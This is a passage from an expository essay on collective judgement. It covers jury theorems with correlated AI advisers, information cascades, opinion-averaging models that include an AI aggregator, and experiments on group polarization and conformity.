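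Much smaller correlations can do harm in large groups. In Karge's simplest case, where the adviser is only as accurate as the voters, the correlation equals the square of the probability of following the adviser. If each voter has a one-in-six chance of following the adviser, the correlation is 1/36, or just under 0.03, which a survey could easily miss.

Whether a common adviser is harmful also depends on how good the group would have been without it. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 68% of the time. If each follows an adviser that is right 80% of the time on half of the questions, chosen independently, this rises to 79%. AI mediators usually work with groups of about that size, so a trial that scored groups one at a time could show a clear benefit. The result changes if the answers of a thousand such groups are pooled. Without the adviser,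 a majority of the groups would almost always be right. If they all used the same adviser, a majority would be wrong whenever it was wrong, which is one time in five. No single group would notice this loss, because it appears only in the pooled answer. Even a single group of 101 such voters would do better by following the adviser half the time only if the adviser were right more than 98% of the time.

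### Panels of AI advisers

An obvious remedy is to ask several advisers instead of one. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) examined what a user of such a panel would see, starting with ideal advisers whose errors are independent. Even these advisers often disagree. With 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. With 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time, all 14 are right on fewer than 1% of questions.

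The researchers then simulated panels of 14 advisers with correlated errors. The data were synthetic, not answers from real AI systems. The correlation in the table is between the advisers' hidden scores, which the simulation used to derive their verdicts.

| Simulated correlation | Questions on which at least two advisers dissent | Questions on which all 14 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent, calculated) | 95% | 1 in 20 million |
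| 0.2 | 82.5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 1 in 66 |

Correlation therefore makes the panel look more united while making its unanimous mistakes far more common. Someone who can't check the answer can't tell a panel that is unanimously wrong from one that is unanimously right. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often an independent panel would. Too few splits would be a sign of shared errors, although easy questions also produce few splits, and nobody has yet validated the method on real panels. Positive correlation doesn't always make the majority less accurate. Sasahara and colleagues give an example of three correlated advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% if they were independent.

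Real models share many of their errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions, all with known correct verdicts. Asking the same model several times added almost no information, since the typical correlation between its repeated answers was 1.00. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the same kind of hidden score as in the simulation. By Li and Hai's formula for identical advisers, an infinitely large panel of models with that correlation, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model alone. Sasahara and colleagues cite another 2026 audit, in which nine leading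 models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Li and Hai show that unanimity can be weaker evidence than near-unanimity when the models' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose five models review a proposal that is as likely to be good as bad. If it is good, each model approves it independently with probability 0.8. If it is bad, there is a 10% chance that it contains a flaw that fools all five, and otherwise each approves it independently with probability 0.2. After four approvals and one rejection, the proposal is almost 99% likely to be good. After five approvals, it is only about 77% likely to be good, because a bad proposal is much more likely to fool all five models than exactly four.

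In practice, Li and Hai gained only a little from taking correlation into account. Majority voting scored 60.25 on their measure of error. Adjusting the required number of approvals to how serious each kind of mistake was reduced this to 52.50, and modelling the correlations as well reduced it to 50.77. All the items had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how correlated the models would be on questions of value.

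### Sharing reasons and sharing errors

Discussion is a common cause of people's votes, since it gives everyone the same arguments and facts. Many theorists have worried that it therefore destroys the independence on which the wisdom of a crowd depends. Others have replied that voters remain independent as long as they vote in private. Dietrich shows that each side is right about a different question. Across many discussions, members' errors are correlated, because some discussions make everyone more likely to be wrong. Within one discussion, with everything said in it held fixed, private votes can still be independent, though the discussion has changed how likely each person is to be right.

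People can lose their independence without the group becoming less accurate. Suppose each of 101 people has a different clue about turnout, and each clue independently points to the truth 60% of the time. If they each vote by their own clue without talking, the majority is right 98% of the time. If they share all their clues and vote for the answer that most clues support, they all vote alike and are still right 98% of the time. If they all copy one member instead, they also vote alike but are right only 60% of the time.

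The votes are perfectly correlated both in the group that shared its clues and in the group that copied. The formula therefore gives each group an effective size of one and can't distinguish them from votes cast after a discussion. To tell them apart, we have to count the separate sources behind the votes. There are 101 in the group that shared its clues and one in the group that copied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation makes people more alike by spreading their sources among them, but it also gives each person a wider range of sources.

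Sharing reasons can work better than just counting votes, because people learn whose evidence is stronger. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) considers five voters, of whom two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better voters alone. If the better two decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't, the group is right 92.7% of the time. Discussing reasons is one way to find out whose votes should count for more, although the group may defer to whoever sounds most confident.

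Dietrich and Spiekermann see their revised theorem as a defence of deliberation and education. In Condorcet's version both look unnecessary, since a large crowd is nearly infallible without them. In the revised version they matter because they can turn hard questions into easy ones. They can also turn easy questions into hard ones, for example if a participant or an adviser introduces a convincing false statistic that misleads the whole group.

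How much people's agreement with a source shows depends on whether they would have disagreed had it been wrong. Alvin Goldman made this point in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) with the example of a guru whose blind followers repeat the guru's opinion whether it is true or false. Their number therefore adds no evidence to what the guru has said. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise note that when most people blindly follow one leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. A similar problem arises in an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and stop revealing what they know themselves.

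Goldman's test has degrees. Compare how likely a person is to agree with the adviser when the adviser is right and when it is wrong:

- A blind follower agrees with probability 1 in both cases. The ratio is 1, and the agreement is worth nothing.
- A voter from the earlier example, who follows the adviser half the time, agrees with probability 0.8 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. The ratio is about 1.14.
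- A voter who ignores the adviser agrees with probability 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The ratio is 1.5, so one such voter is worth about three of the half-followers.
- Someone who checks the adviser's argument might accept 90% of its correct conclusions and 45% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 2.

Someone who checks an AI adviser's argument has been influenced by the adviser, but their agreement is still better evidence than that of someone who never consulted it. Likewise, a participant's approval of an AI mediator's draft counts as evidence only if they would have rejected a worse one.

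### Whether the theorem applies to values

Every question so far has been one of fact, with a right answer. The theorem applies to questions about values only if they have right answers too.

For a moral realist, moral questions have correct answers, and the mathematics is the same as for turnout, but the conditions are much harder to defend. On factual matters, Dietrich argues that lasting incompetence is unlikely, since people who noticed that they were usually wrong could simply reverse their answers. Nobody gets that feedback on moral questions, so we need some other reason to trust people's judgment. Romaniega Sancho shows how much depends on having one: if voters' accuracies are drawn independently from a distribution centred on one half, the probability that majorities become reliable as the group grows is zero. A realist can reply that we aren't so ignorant, because people do seem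 to correct moral mistakes when they hear from those who suffer by them. Independence is also a problem, because people raised in the same moral tradition share a powerful common influence. Agreement between traditions that developed separately is therefore better evidence than agreement among the same number of people within one tradition.

Another answer is that a value judgement is correct for a person if they would endorse it on full consideration, which doesn't require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems need only a fact that doesn't depend on the group's size, deliberation or vote, and this could be a fact about what a society already accepts. The theorem applies most easily when people share an aim. In one of Dietrich's examples, a group wants to take the cheaper of two day trips but disagrees about which is cheaper.

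When people's considered aims differ, their votes no longer concern the same fact. Ana and Ben are each voting on what they themselves would endorse, so a majority of 101 such votes doesn't estimate any single fact. The theorem can apply again if the group votes on one question about itself, such as whether most of its members would support fines if they had more information and time. It can also apply to Ana alone, who could judge her own values several times in different ways and see whether the results agree. But if she does all her reflecting with one chatbot, the results share a source and are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

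Even then, the fact must not depend on the votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude cases in which opinions make themselves correct, as when predictions of a bank run cause the run. Yudkowsky's extrapolation comes close to this, because it is defined by what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". If the present discussion is part of growing up together, it can change what the participants are trying to estimate. A mediator that leads everyone to a view might then be making that view correct instead of helping them discover it. Anyone who uses a jury theorem here has to define what people would endorse in a way that excludes the discussion under test.

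If, as sceptics hold, questions about values have no correct answers, the theorem does not apply to them. Sasahara and colleagues limit their analysis to questions with a ground truth, such as whether two drugs interact, and warn that treating a question of fairness as settled can hide legitimate disagreement. A sceptic can still apply the theorem to the factual beliefs behind people's values, and can still ask how many separate sources an agreement rests on. If 101 people oppose fines because one adviser described the issue to all of them in the same terms, their agreement expresses fewer people's own judgement than it seems to, even if nobody could be right or wrong about fines.

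## Cascades and opinion averaging: how groups agree without learning

Jury theorems take people's votes as given and show how reliable the majority is. Two families of models describe how those votes come to be alike. In cascade models, people answer one after another and see the earlier answers. In averaging models, people talk repeatedly and their opinions move closer together each time. In both, a group can agree completely while using very little of what its members know.

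### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of cascades. Suppose people say in turn whether fining non-voters raises turnout, and yes and no are equally likely to be right beforehand. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the clues are independent given the right answer. People see the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. They reason correctly, want only to be right, and toss a coin if both answers look equally likely. Suppose the right answer is yes.

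- Ana goes first and follows her clue, so she says yes with probability 0.7.
- Ben can infer Ana's clue from her answer. If his own clue matches it, he agrees with her. If not, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Both therefore say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, both say no with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and they split with probability 0.21.
- If Ana and Ben split, Carla is in the position Ana was in and follows her own clue. If they both said yes, Carla says yes whatever her clue. Even with a clue pointing to no, she thinks yes is 57% likely, because her clue cancels Ana's and Ben's answer is still slight evidence for yes.
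- Dan knows that Carla would have said yes either way, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was and copies too, as does everyone after him.

A cascade has almost always started by the tenth person, and it settles on the right answer with probability 0.595/0.79, or about 75%. Three people voting privately by their own clues would have a correct majority 78% of the time, which is better than even a million people answering in sequence.

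Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine have a private signal favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the prior odds and chooses A. Everyone else follows, without anyone being careless or wanting to conform, even though the group's combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would the rest. Banerjee calls this harm to later people a herd externality.

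### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade contains only the information in one or two clues, however many people join it. Before considering her own clue, the thousandth person thinks yes is 75% likely, as Carla did. A small piece of public evidence can therefore break the cascade. Suppose a report that is right 65% of the time points against fines. People whose own clue points to no now think no is more likely and say so, while people whose clue points to yes still say yes. Answers again depend on people's own clues, so later people can learn from those answers.

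Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing deviants, which becomes more stable as more people conform. They also calculate how much occasional public evidence helps. When private clues are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades are correct by the thousandth person. That share rises to 86% if one equally accurate public clue comes out per thousand people on average, and to 98% with ten.

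They suggest a possible real case in a New Mexico village, where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. We can't tell from the adoption figures alone whether the villagers were copying one another at first or simply tried the corn and disliked it.

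### What changes when people see reasons

If people could see one another's clues as well as their answers, nothing would change until the point where a cascade begins. After that, people might still answer against their own clues, but others would see those clues and could take them into account. A long enough run of contrary clues would change everyone's answer, so a large group would end up right.

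Giving reasons in a discussion resembles sharing clues, but only as long as people keep giving them. *Group Judgments* (2004) finds that some members of deliberating groups withhold information because of what they learn from others' statements, and some because of social pressure. Someone who says "I agree with Ana" has withheld a clue, even if they were free to share it. Reasons can also repeat, as when five people cite the same newspaper article.

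Asking for a probability or a rating instead of a yes or no also helps, because it shows how confident people are and can reveal each person's clue. Critics of the early models argued that herds disappear if people choose from a continuous range. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) argues that herds can form even then, once the model no longer makes investors move in a fixed order. Asking for a number is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not prevent herding.

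### An AI summary that reports the count

A cascade can start even if participants see only a running tally. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that, in the model, knowing how far yes is ahead of no is as good as knowing the full sequence of answers. Suppose an AI summary on a consultation platform shows each new participant how many people have agreed so far. Once one side leads by two, everyone has reason to copy it. If the summary later shows that 1,000 of 1,001 people agree, an official could easily read this as a thousand judgements, when it might reflect little more than the judgements of two people.

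Both 1992 papers suggest hiding the early answers. Banerjee argues that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the turnout example, if the first 11 people answer blind and everyone after them sees the count, the cascade is right about 93% of the time instead of 75%. The Habermas Machine follows this rule for opening opinions but not for the later critiques. Withholding the count is also not enough if the summary mentions "broad support".

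A summary that listed the separate reasons people had given, with their sources, would be safer than one that counted how many people held each view. A participant with contrary evidence could see that it was missing and add it.

The AI may also offer its own answer. If it is right 75% of the time and each participant's clue is right 70% of the time, a participant who reads the AI's answer first should follow it even when their own clue points to a different answer. Everyone then copies the AI, and the group never learns what anyone's clue was. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that in this situation most people would be better off if the first to answer were slightly less accurate than the others, because the next person would then rely on their own clue. They also note that it may be best for the best-informed to answer last. By this reasoning, an AI adviser should collect people's answers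 before showing them its own. Laboratory experiments can test how readily real people copy in these conditions.

### Averaging opinions

In most discussions people hear one another more than once. Morris DeGroot's model of 1974 represents this with a simple rule, in which each person's new view is a weighted average of the views they have just heard, possibly including their own:

p(t + 1) = T p(t)

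Here p(t) lists everyone's views in round t, and each row of the table T shows how much weight one person gives to each view. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are estimating the probability that fines raise turnout. In every round, each gives half the weight to their own view. Ana splits the other half between Ben and Carla, Ben gives it to Ana, and Carla gives it to Ben.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Carla |
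|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 65% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 63% | 48% |
| 3 | 54% | 58% | 55% |
| Eventually | 56% | 56% | 56% |

After three rounds, the gap has shrunk from 70 percentage points to about four, although nobody has received new evidence since the start. Ana hears her own opinion back from Ben and treats it as fresh support. Views converge in this way whenever everyone is connected to everyone else, at least indirectly, and the views don't oscillate. This is true even if the starting views are random numbers.

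The final view is a weighted average of the starting views. A person's weight, or influence, depends on how much attention they get and on how influential their listeners are. Here Ana and Ben each have 40% of the weight and Carla has 20%, because only Ana listens to her. The consensus of 56% is therefore higher than the simple average of 50%.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask when such a group finds the truth. They assume that each starting view equals the truth plus an independent error with mean zero. As the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, their error never averages out.

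Suppose that each person in a network talks to ten others and to one adviser, who listens to everybody, and that each of them, including the adviser, divides their attention equally. When attention is mutual and equally divided, influence is proportional to the number of connections, so the adviser has 1/12 of the total influence whether the network contains a thousand people or a billion. If the adviser starts out wrong by 24 points, the consensus will be wrong by about two. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a small group to which everyone pays some attention, even indirectly, will prevent the crowd from reaching the truth. They also find that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy, so rapid convergence in a mediated discussion is not evidence that the group is right.

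The condition may not be enough when many people start with no opinion, as on an unfamiliar policy question. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that the outcome may then reflect only a fraction of the available information, even in networks that would otherwise pool all of it. An informed person's weight depends on their own connections and on how many uninformed people are closer to them than to any other informed person.

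Golub and Jackson note that the same equations describe people who adjust their behaviour to match their neighbours or to escape social pressure. Fitting the model to a discussion therefore can't show whether the participants were learning from one another or conforming.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the averaging model to stubborn people, who keep giving some weight to their starting view. Suppose Ana starts at 1 and Ben at 0, and in each round both give 20% of the weight to their own starting view and 80% to the average of their current views. They end at 0.6 and 0.4, closer together but still divided. If only Ana is stubborn, both end at 1, even though she gives most of the weight to the average, because Ben gives none to his starting view. An AI adviser that never changes its answer can likewise bring a whole group to that answer if every member yields a little.

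### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Many AI systems change their answers, partly because people's opinions enter their training data or the summaries they write. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, argues that we should consider the actual and possible effects of public deliberation when judging methods of combining opinions. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI aggregator to DeGroot's network. It combines people's current views and reports the result to everyone, so discussion and the combining of opinions affect each other.

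After an opening round in which people hear only one another, the model repeats three steps:

- The AI takes a weighted average of current views: m(t) = Σ αᵢ pᵢ(t). The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the data.
- It updates its output: a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t). The number ρ is the AI's memory. A low ρ means that its output closely tracks current opinion.
- People update their views: pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t), where βᵢ is person i's reliance on the AI.

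If memory and reliance are all above 0 and below 1, and the network is connected and doesn't oscillate, everyone converges on one view. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between that view and the simple average of all the starting views. The average is the best available estimate if the starting views are independent and equally accurate. The AI improves learning if it makes the gap smaller.

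The consensus has an exact formula:

consensus = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + sum of z), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹

α is the row of training weights, B is a matrix whose diagonal entries are people's reliance on the AI, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up all the routes by which an opinion can travel through conversation. Longer routes count less because people give part of their attention to the AI at each step. The consensus is still a weighted average of the starting views, but the weights now depend on the AI's training data, memory and popularity as well as on who talks to whom.

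### A majority and a minority

Suppose that a population has a majority three times the size of its minority. All the majority start at 1 and all the minority at 0, so the equal-weight benchmark is 0.75. Two people from the same group are seven times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups, a ratio that Acemoglu and colleagues call homophily. On average, majority members then give about 95% of their attention to their own group, and minority members give 70% to theirs. The AI's memory is 0.5 and everyone's reliance on it is 0.3. The formulas give these results:

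| | Majority's training weight | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.868 | 0.118 |
| AI trained in proportion to group size | 0.75 | 0.797 | 0.047 |
| AI trained mostly on the majority | 0.95 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

Everyone agrees completely in all three cases, so a final survey would show no spread of opinion. Yet one AI cuts the error by more than half, and the other increases it by about 40%.

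When both groups rely on the AI equally, the consensus is a weighted average of the majority's training weight and the consensus without AI, here with weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. With proportional training, the consensus is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.868, or about 0.80. The AI reduces the error for training weights between about 0.47 and 0.87, and removes it at about 0.67. The best AI therefore gives the majority less than its share of the population, to offset the extra influence the majority already has through conversation.

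Memory matters because people's first opinions are the only independent information in the model. An AI with a very long memory keeps repeating a summary of those opinions, like a stubborn person whose fixed view is a fair average. An AI with a short memory soon takes in opinions that conversation and its own earlier output have already distorted. With proportional training, the consensus is 0.77 if memory is 0.9 and 0.81 if memory is 0.1.

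### Why no training weight may be safe

The designers of a real system won't know exactly how divided the population is or which group will use the system more. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask which training weights would improve learning for every pattern of reliance and across a range of homophily. They prove that essentially no training weight passes this test when the AI's memory is below a certain threshold, and that some do when it is above. The threshold is at least 0.5, so an AI that replaces at least half of its output in each round always fails.

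The theorem assumes a range of homophily that reaches more than 20 times the ratio of group sizes. Here that means people would have to be over 60 times as likely to have a link within their group as across groups, which may seem extreme. But uneven reliance alone can produce the problem. With homophily fixed at 7 and memory at 0.5, the formulas give two incompatible requirements:

- If almost nobody in the majority uses the AI, the majority's training weight must be below about 0.59. Otherwise the AI mainly brings more of the majority's opinion to the minority.
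- If the majority relies on it almost completely and the minority hardly at all, the weight must be above about 0.66. Otherwise the AI overcorrects.

No weight satisfies both. With a memory of 0.9, any weight between about 0.64 and 0.78 works, including the proportional one.

A round in the model is a round of conversation, so a chatbot retrained once a year would have a long memory, while a summary that refreshes during a meeting would have a short one. By this reasoning, live summaries are riskier than summaries of what people wrote before they met. But nobody has yet estimated these quantities for a real system, and the model's AI outputs a single number instead of text.

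If the majority's weight in the AI's training exceeds r²/(r² + 1), where r is the ratio of majority to minority size, the AI increases the error however divided the population is. More homophily then increases the error further. When the majority is three times the size of the minority, the threshold is a weight of 0.9.

The effect of favouring the minority is less predictable. Suppose the AI gives the majority a weight of 0.4, everyone's reliance is 0.05 and memory is 0.5. With homophily of 1.1, the groups mix almost freely and there is little to correct, so the AI raises the learning gap from 0.009 to 0.024. With homophily of 7, it lowers the gap from 0.118 to 0.039. With homophily of 100, it raises the gap from 0.148 to 0.168, because the groups have too little contact to correct the AI's bias. Giving extra weight to under-represented voices could therefore help or harm learning, depending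 on a social network that the developer can't see.

### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two topics, each known firsthand to only one group. For example, farmers might know about water shortages and factory workers about local jobs. A local aggregator is trained only on input from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. A global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics.

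In the next table, a score of 1 means the consensus fully reflects what the informed group knew, and 0 means it reflects none of that knowledge. The global AI is trained proportionally, as described above. For the local aggregators, reliance is 0.3 in the informed group and 0.1 in the other.

| | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| One global AI | 0.80 | 0.20 |
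| Two local aggregators | 0.94 | 0.49 |

With a global AI, the two scores always add up to 1, because any weight given to one group is taken from the other. Local aggregators don't have this trade-off. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

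Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. People who know nothing about a topic start with a view of 0, and the network averages that 0 in as if it were an opinion. The local aggregators avoid the problem because their designer already knows whom to ignore. A designer may be able to tell who knows about water shortages, but in a dispute over assisted dying, doctors, disabled people and religious communities could each claim to be the group that knows.

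### When there is no true answer

These models need reinterpreting when the question is about values, such as how wrong it is to punish people for not voting. In the cascade model, a clue could be a person's imperfect sense of what they would endorse after full consideration. Ana's answer then helps Ben only to the extent that their considered values are alike, so he has less reason to copy her if he knows their values differ. People who wrongly assume that everyone shares their values could still start a cascade, and it would lead some of them away from what they care about.

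In the averaging models, the equal-weight benchmark becomes a standard of fairness, under which each person's starting view counts equally, rather than an estimate of the truth. The consensus of 0.87 then means that a quarter of the population had 13% of the influence. That may be seriously unfair, but it does not mean that the group reached the wrong answer. It is also doubtful that extrapolation should weight starting views equally, since people may hold them before they have thought about the question.

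Averaging also leaves out much of what happens when people reflect. A group can't move outside the range of its starting views, and nobody in the model discovers a new option or drops a belief after hearing a reason. The jurors who discussed the Bloomfield Track did change their beliefs about the road, and those changes helped explain their new preferences.

The two groups might also have different considered values, with the majority still at 1 and the minority still at 0 after full reflection. Every consensus, including the one at 0.75, would then misrepresent at least one group. Stubborn people can prevent a group from pooling what it knows about a question of fact, but on this question their stubbornness might keep them close to their own values.

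## Laboratory experiments on groups without AI

Models of cascades and averaging assume rules for how people respond to one another. In an experiment, researchers can observe how people actually respond and control who hears what. That control lets them trace a change of opinion to its cause, which they can't do by surveying people before and after an ordinary discussion.

### Group polarization

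In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked groups of management students to advise imaginary people facing risky choices. One had a secure job and an offer of a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each student privately gave the lowest chance of the company surviving at which they would recommend the move. Each group then discussed the case until it agreed on a figure, and the students answered privately again. Twelve of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their members had beforehand, and the private answers also shifted toward more risk.

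Psychologists called this the risky shift, but in later experiments groups became more cautious on some dilemmas. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) found a more general pattern among secondary-school students in Paris. The students began with a fairly good opinion of President de Gaulle and a fairly poor one of Americans. After discussion they thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans. This is group polarization, in which a group's average view moves further in the direction it already leaned.

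Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, notes that researchers often fail to separate a group's joint decision from what its members say anonymously afterwards. A joint decision can be a compromise that matches no member's opinion, so anonymous answers are better evidence that opinions have changed. Members' private answers also shifted in both Stoner's groups and the Paris groups.

In the most relevant experiment, 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports that some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative. The working-paper version (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) adds that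 members of each group ended closer together while the division between the two cities grew. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so the shift was not only a show of loyalty.

A hypothetical example shows how opinions can converge within groups while the groups move apart. Suppose three people in Boulder rate a climate treaty 6, 8 and 10 out of 10, and three in Colorado Springs rate it 2, 4 and 6. After each group discusses the treaty separately, the ratings are 8, 9 and 10 in Boulder and 2, 3 and 4 in Colorado Springs. The standard deviation within each group has halved, from 1.6 to 0.8, but the gap between the two averages has grown from four points to six. The between-group variance, which is the spread of the group averages, has risen from 4 to 9, and the six ratings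 taken together are more spread out than before.

Someone who watched only the Boulder group would have seen its members talk and come to agree. Convergence inside one group is therefore weak evidence that its members have found what anyone would value on reflection. They weren't necessarily wrong, since the two cities started with different values and each might have been getting closer to its own considered view. Sunstein allows that the more extreme view may be the better one.

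### Why groups polarize

According to persuasive-arguments theory, people in a group that leans one way become more extreme because they hear mostly arguments for that side. Suppose each of six people in Boulder knows three arguments for the treaty and one against, and no two people know the same ones. Once they have shared them all, each person knows 18 arguments for and six against. The surplus in favour has grown from two to 12, so each may well favour the treaty more strongly. A Colorado Springs group with the opposite mix of arguments would move just as far the other way.

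The people in this example weighed the reasons available to them and did not give in to pressure, but those reasons were a lopsided sample. Their convergence isn't homogenization in the sense used here, though it falls well short of full consideration. If the two groups then met, everyone would have 24 arguments on each side.

Social-comparison theory instead focuses on how people want to appear to themselves and to others. Someone who thinks they support gun control more strongly than most people may find that the rest of the group supports it even more strongly, and shift further in favor to keep their relative position.

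Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 33 tests from 21 articles concluded that persuasive arguments and social comparison both contribute to group polarization, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Psychologists had disagreed about this for years. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended the view that arguments are enough, while Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron held that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier.

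The two theories make opposite predictions about a group with two opposed camps. If people mainly compare themselves with their own side, discussion should drive the camps apart. If they mainly respond to arguments, it should bring them together, because each side hears reasons it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the camps moved much closer together. Polarization also occurred but was small by comparison. The camps moved less on popular topics, which fits the argument theory, since people have already heard most of the arguments about them. Politeness could also bring opponents together, but it would not obviously have more effect on less popular topics.

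This is the most encouraging laboratory result for anyone who hopes that mixed groups converge by exchanging reasons. But Sunstein cites evidence that such groups give the least weight to low-status members, whose reasons may therefore go unheard. Those members may need to talk among themselves before their arguments can reach anyone else, though doing so risks polarizing them.

Opinions can also become more extreme without new arguments. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who stated their view more often became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated and reused one another's arguments. Sunstein's essay *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* describes experiments in which people became more extreme just from learning that others agreed with them. It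 suggests that agreement makes people more confident and confidence makes them more extreme. A member of such a group could sincerely report having had a long and thoughtful discussion but have learned very little from it.

### Public answers and private beliefs

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat with several others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but the others were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, participants agreed with them about a third of the time. When participants wrote their answers down while the others spoke theirs, agreement with the majority fell by about two-thirds. Most of the agreement was therefore public compliance by people who still believed the correct answer.

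*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) draws on a distinction that Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard made in 1955. Normative influence is conformity for its own sake, for example to avoid disapproval, and need not change what anyone privately believes. Informational influence does change beliefs, because people treat others' answers as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with some participants who could see one another and some who answered anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous participants conformed much less. In another part of the experiment, participants who wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others were much harder to sway.

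Experiments therefore provide good support for using private opening statements, such as those the Habermas Machine collects, to protect against normative influence. These statements don't remove informational influence, which operates even when nobody is watching. Becker notes that compliance can also turn into belief over time, since people like their opinions to match what they have said.

### When influence makes estimates better

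Questions with known answers let researchers check whether a group that converges also gets closer to the truth. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into 12 sessions of 12. Sitting in separate cubicles, the students answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw the average of everyone's estimates, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not agreement, so they had little reason to conform for its own sake.

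Seeing others' estimates sharply reduced the spread of people's estimates without significantly reducing the error of the group's collective estimate. It also made people more confident than those who didn't see others' estimates. The true answer tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range, and this effect was stronger when people saw a single average than when they saw all the estimates. An official who consulted such a group would find close agreement around a figure that might be far from the true answer.

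The arithmetic is worth following, because it shows that individuals can improve while the group does not. For squared errors,

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Here diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 110 and 150. Their average is 110, so the collective error is 10² = 100. The average individual error is about 1,167, and the diversity is about 1,067. If they converge on 105, 110 and 115, the collective error is still 100, but the average individual error falls to about 117. On average, each person can reasonably be more confident than before, although the truth now lies outside the range of their estimates.

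Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more favourable result in an experiment published in 2017. As Becker describes it, 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Some were placed in decentralised networks of 40, where everyone had the same number of connections, and others in centralised networks of 40, where one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. They made an initial estimate and revised it twice, each time after seeing the average of their connections' latest answers. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

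| | Decentralised | Centralised | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the spread of estimates | 43% | 42% | 3% |
| Accuracy of the group's average | Improved: error fell 10% | Depended on the central person | No significant change |

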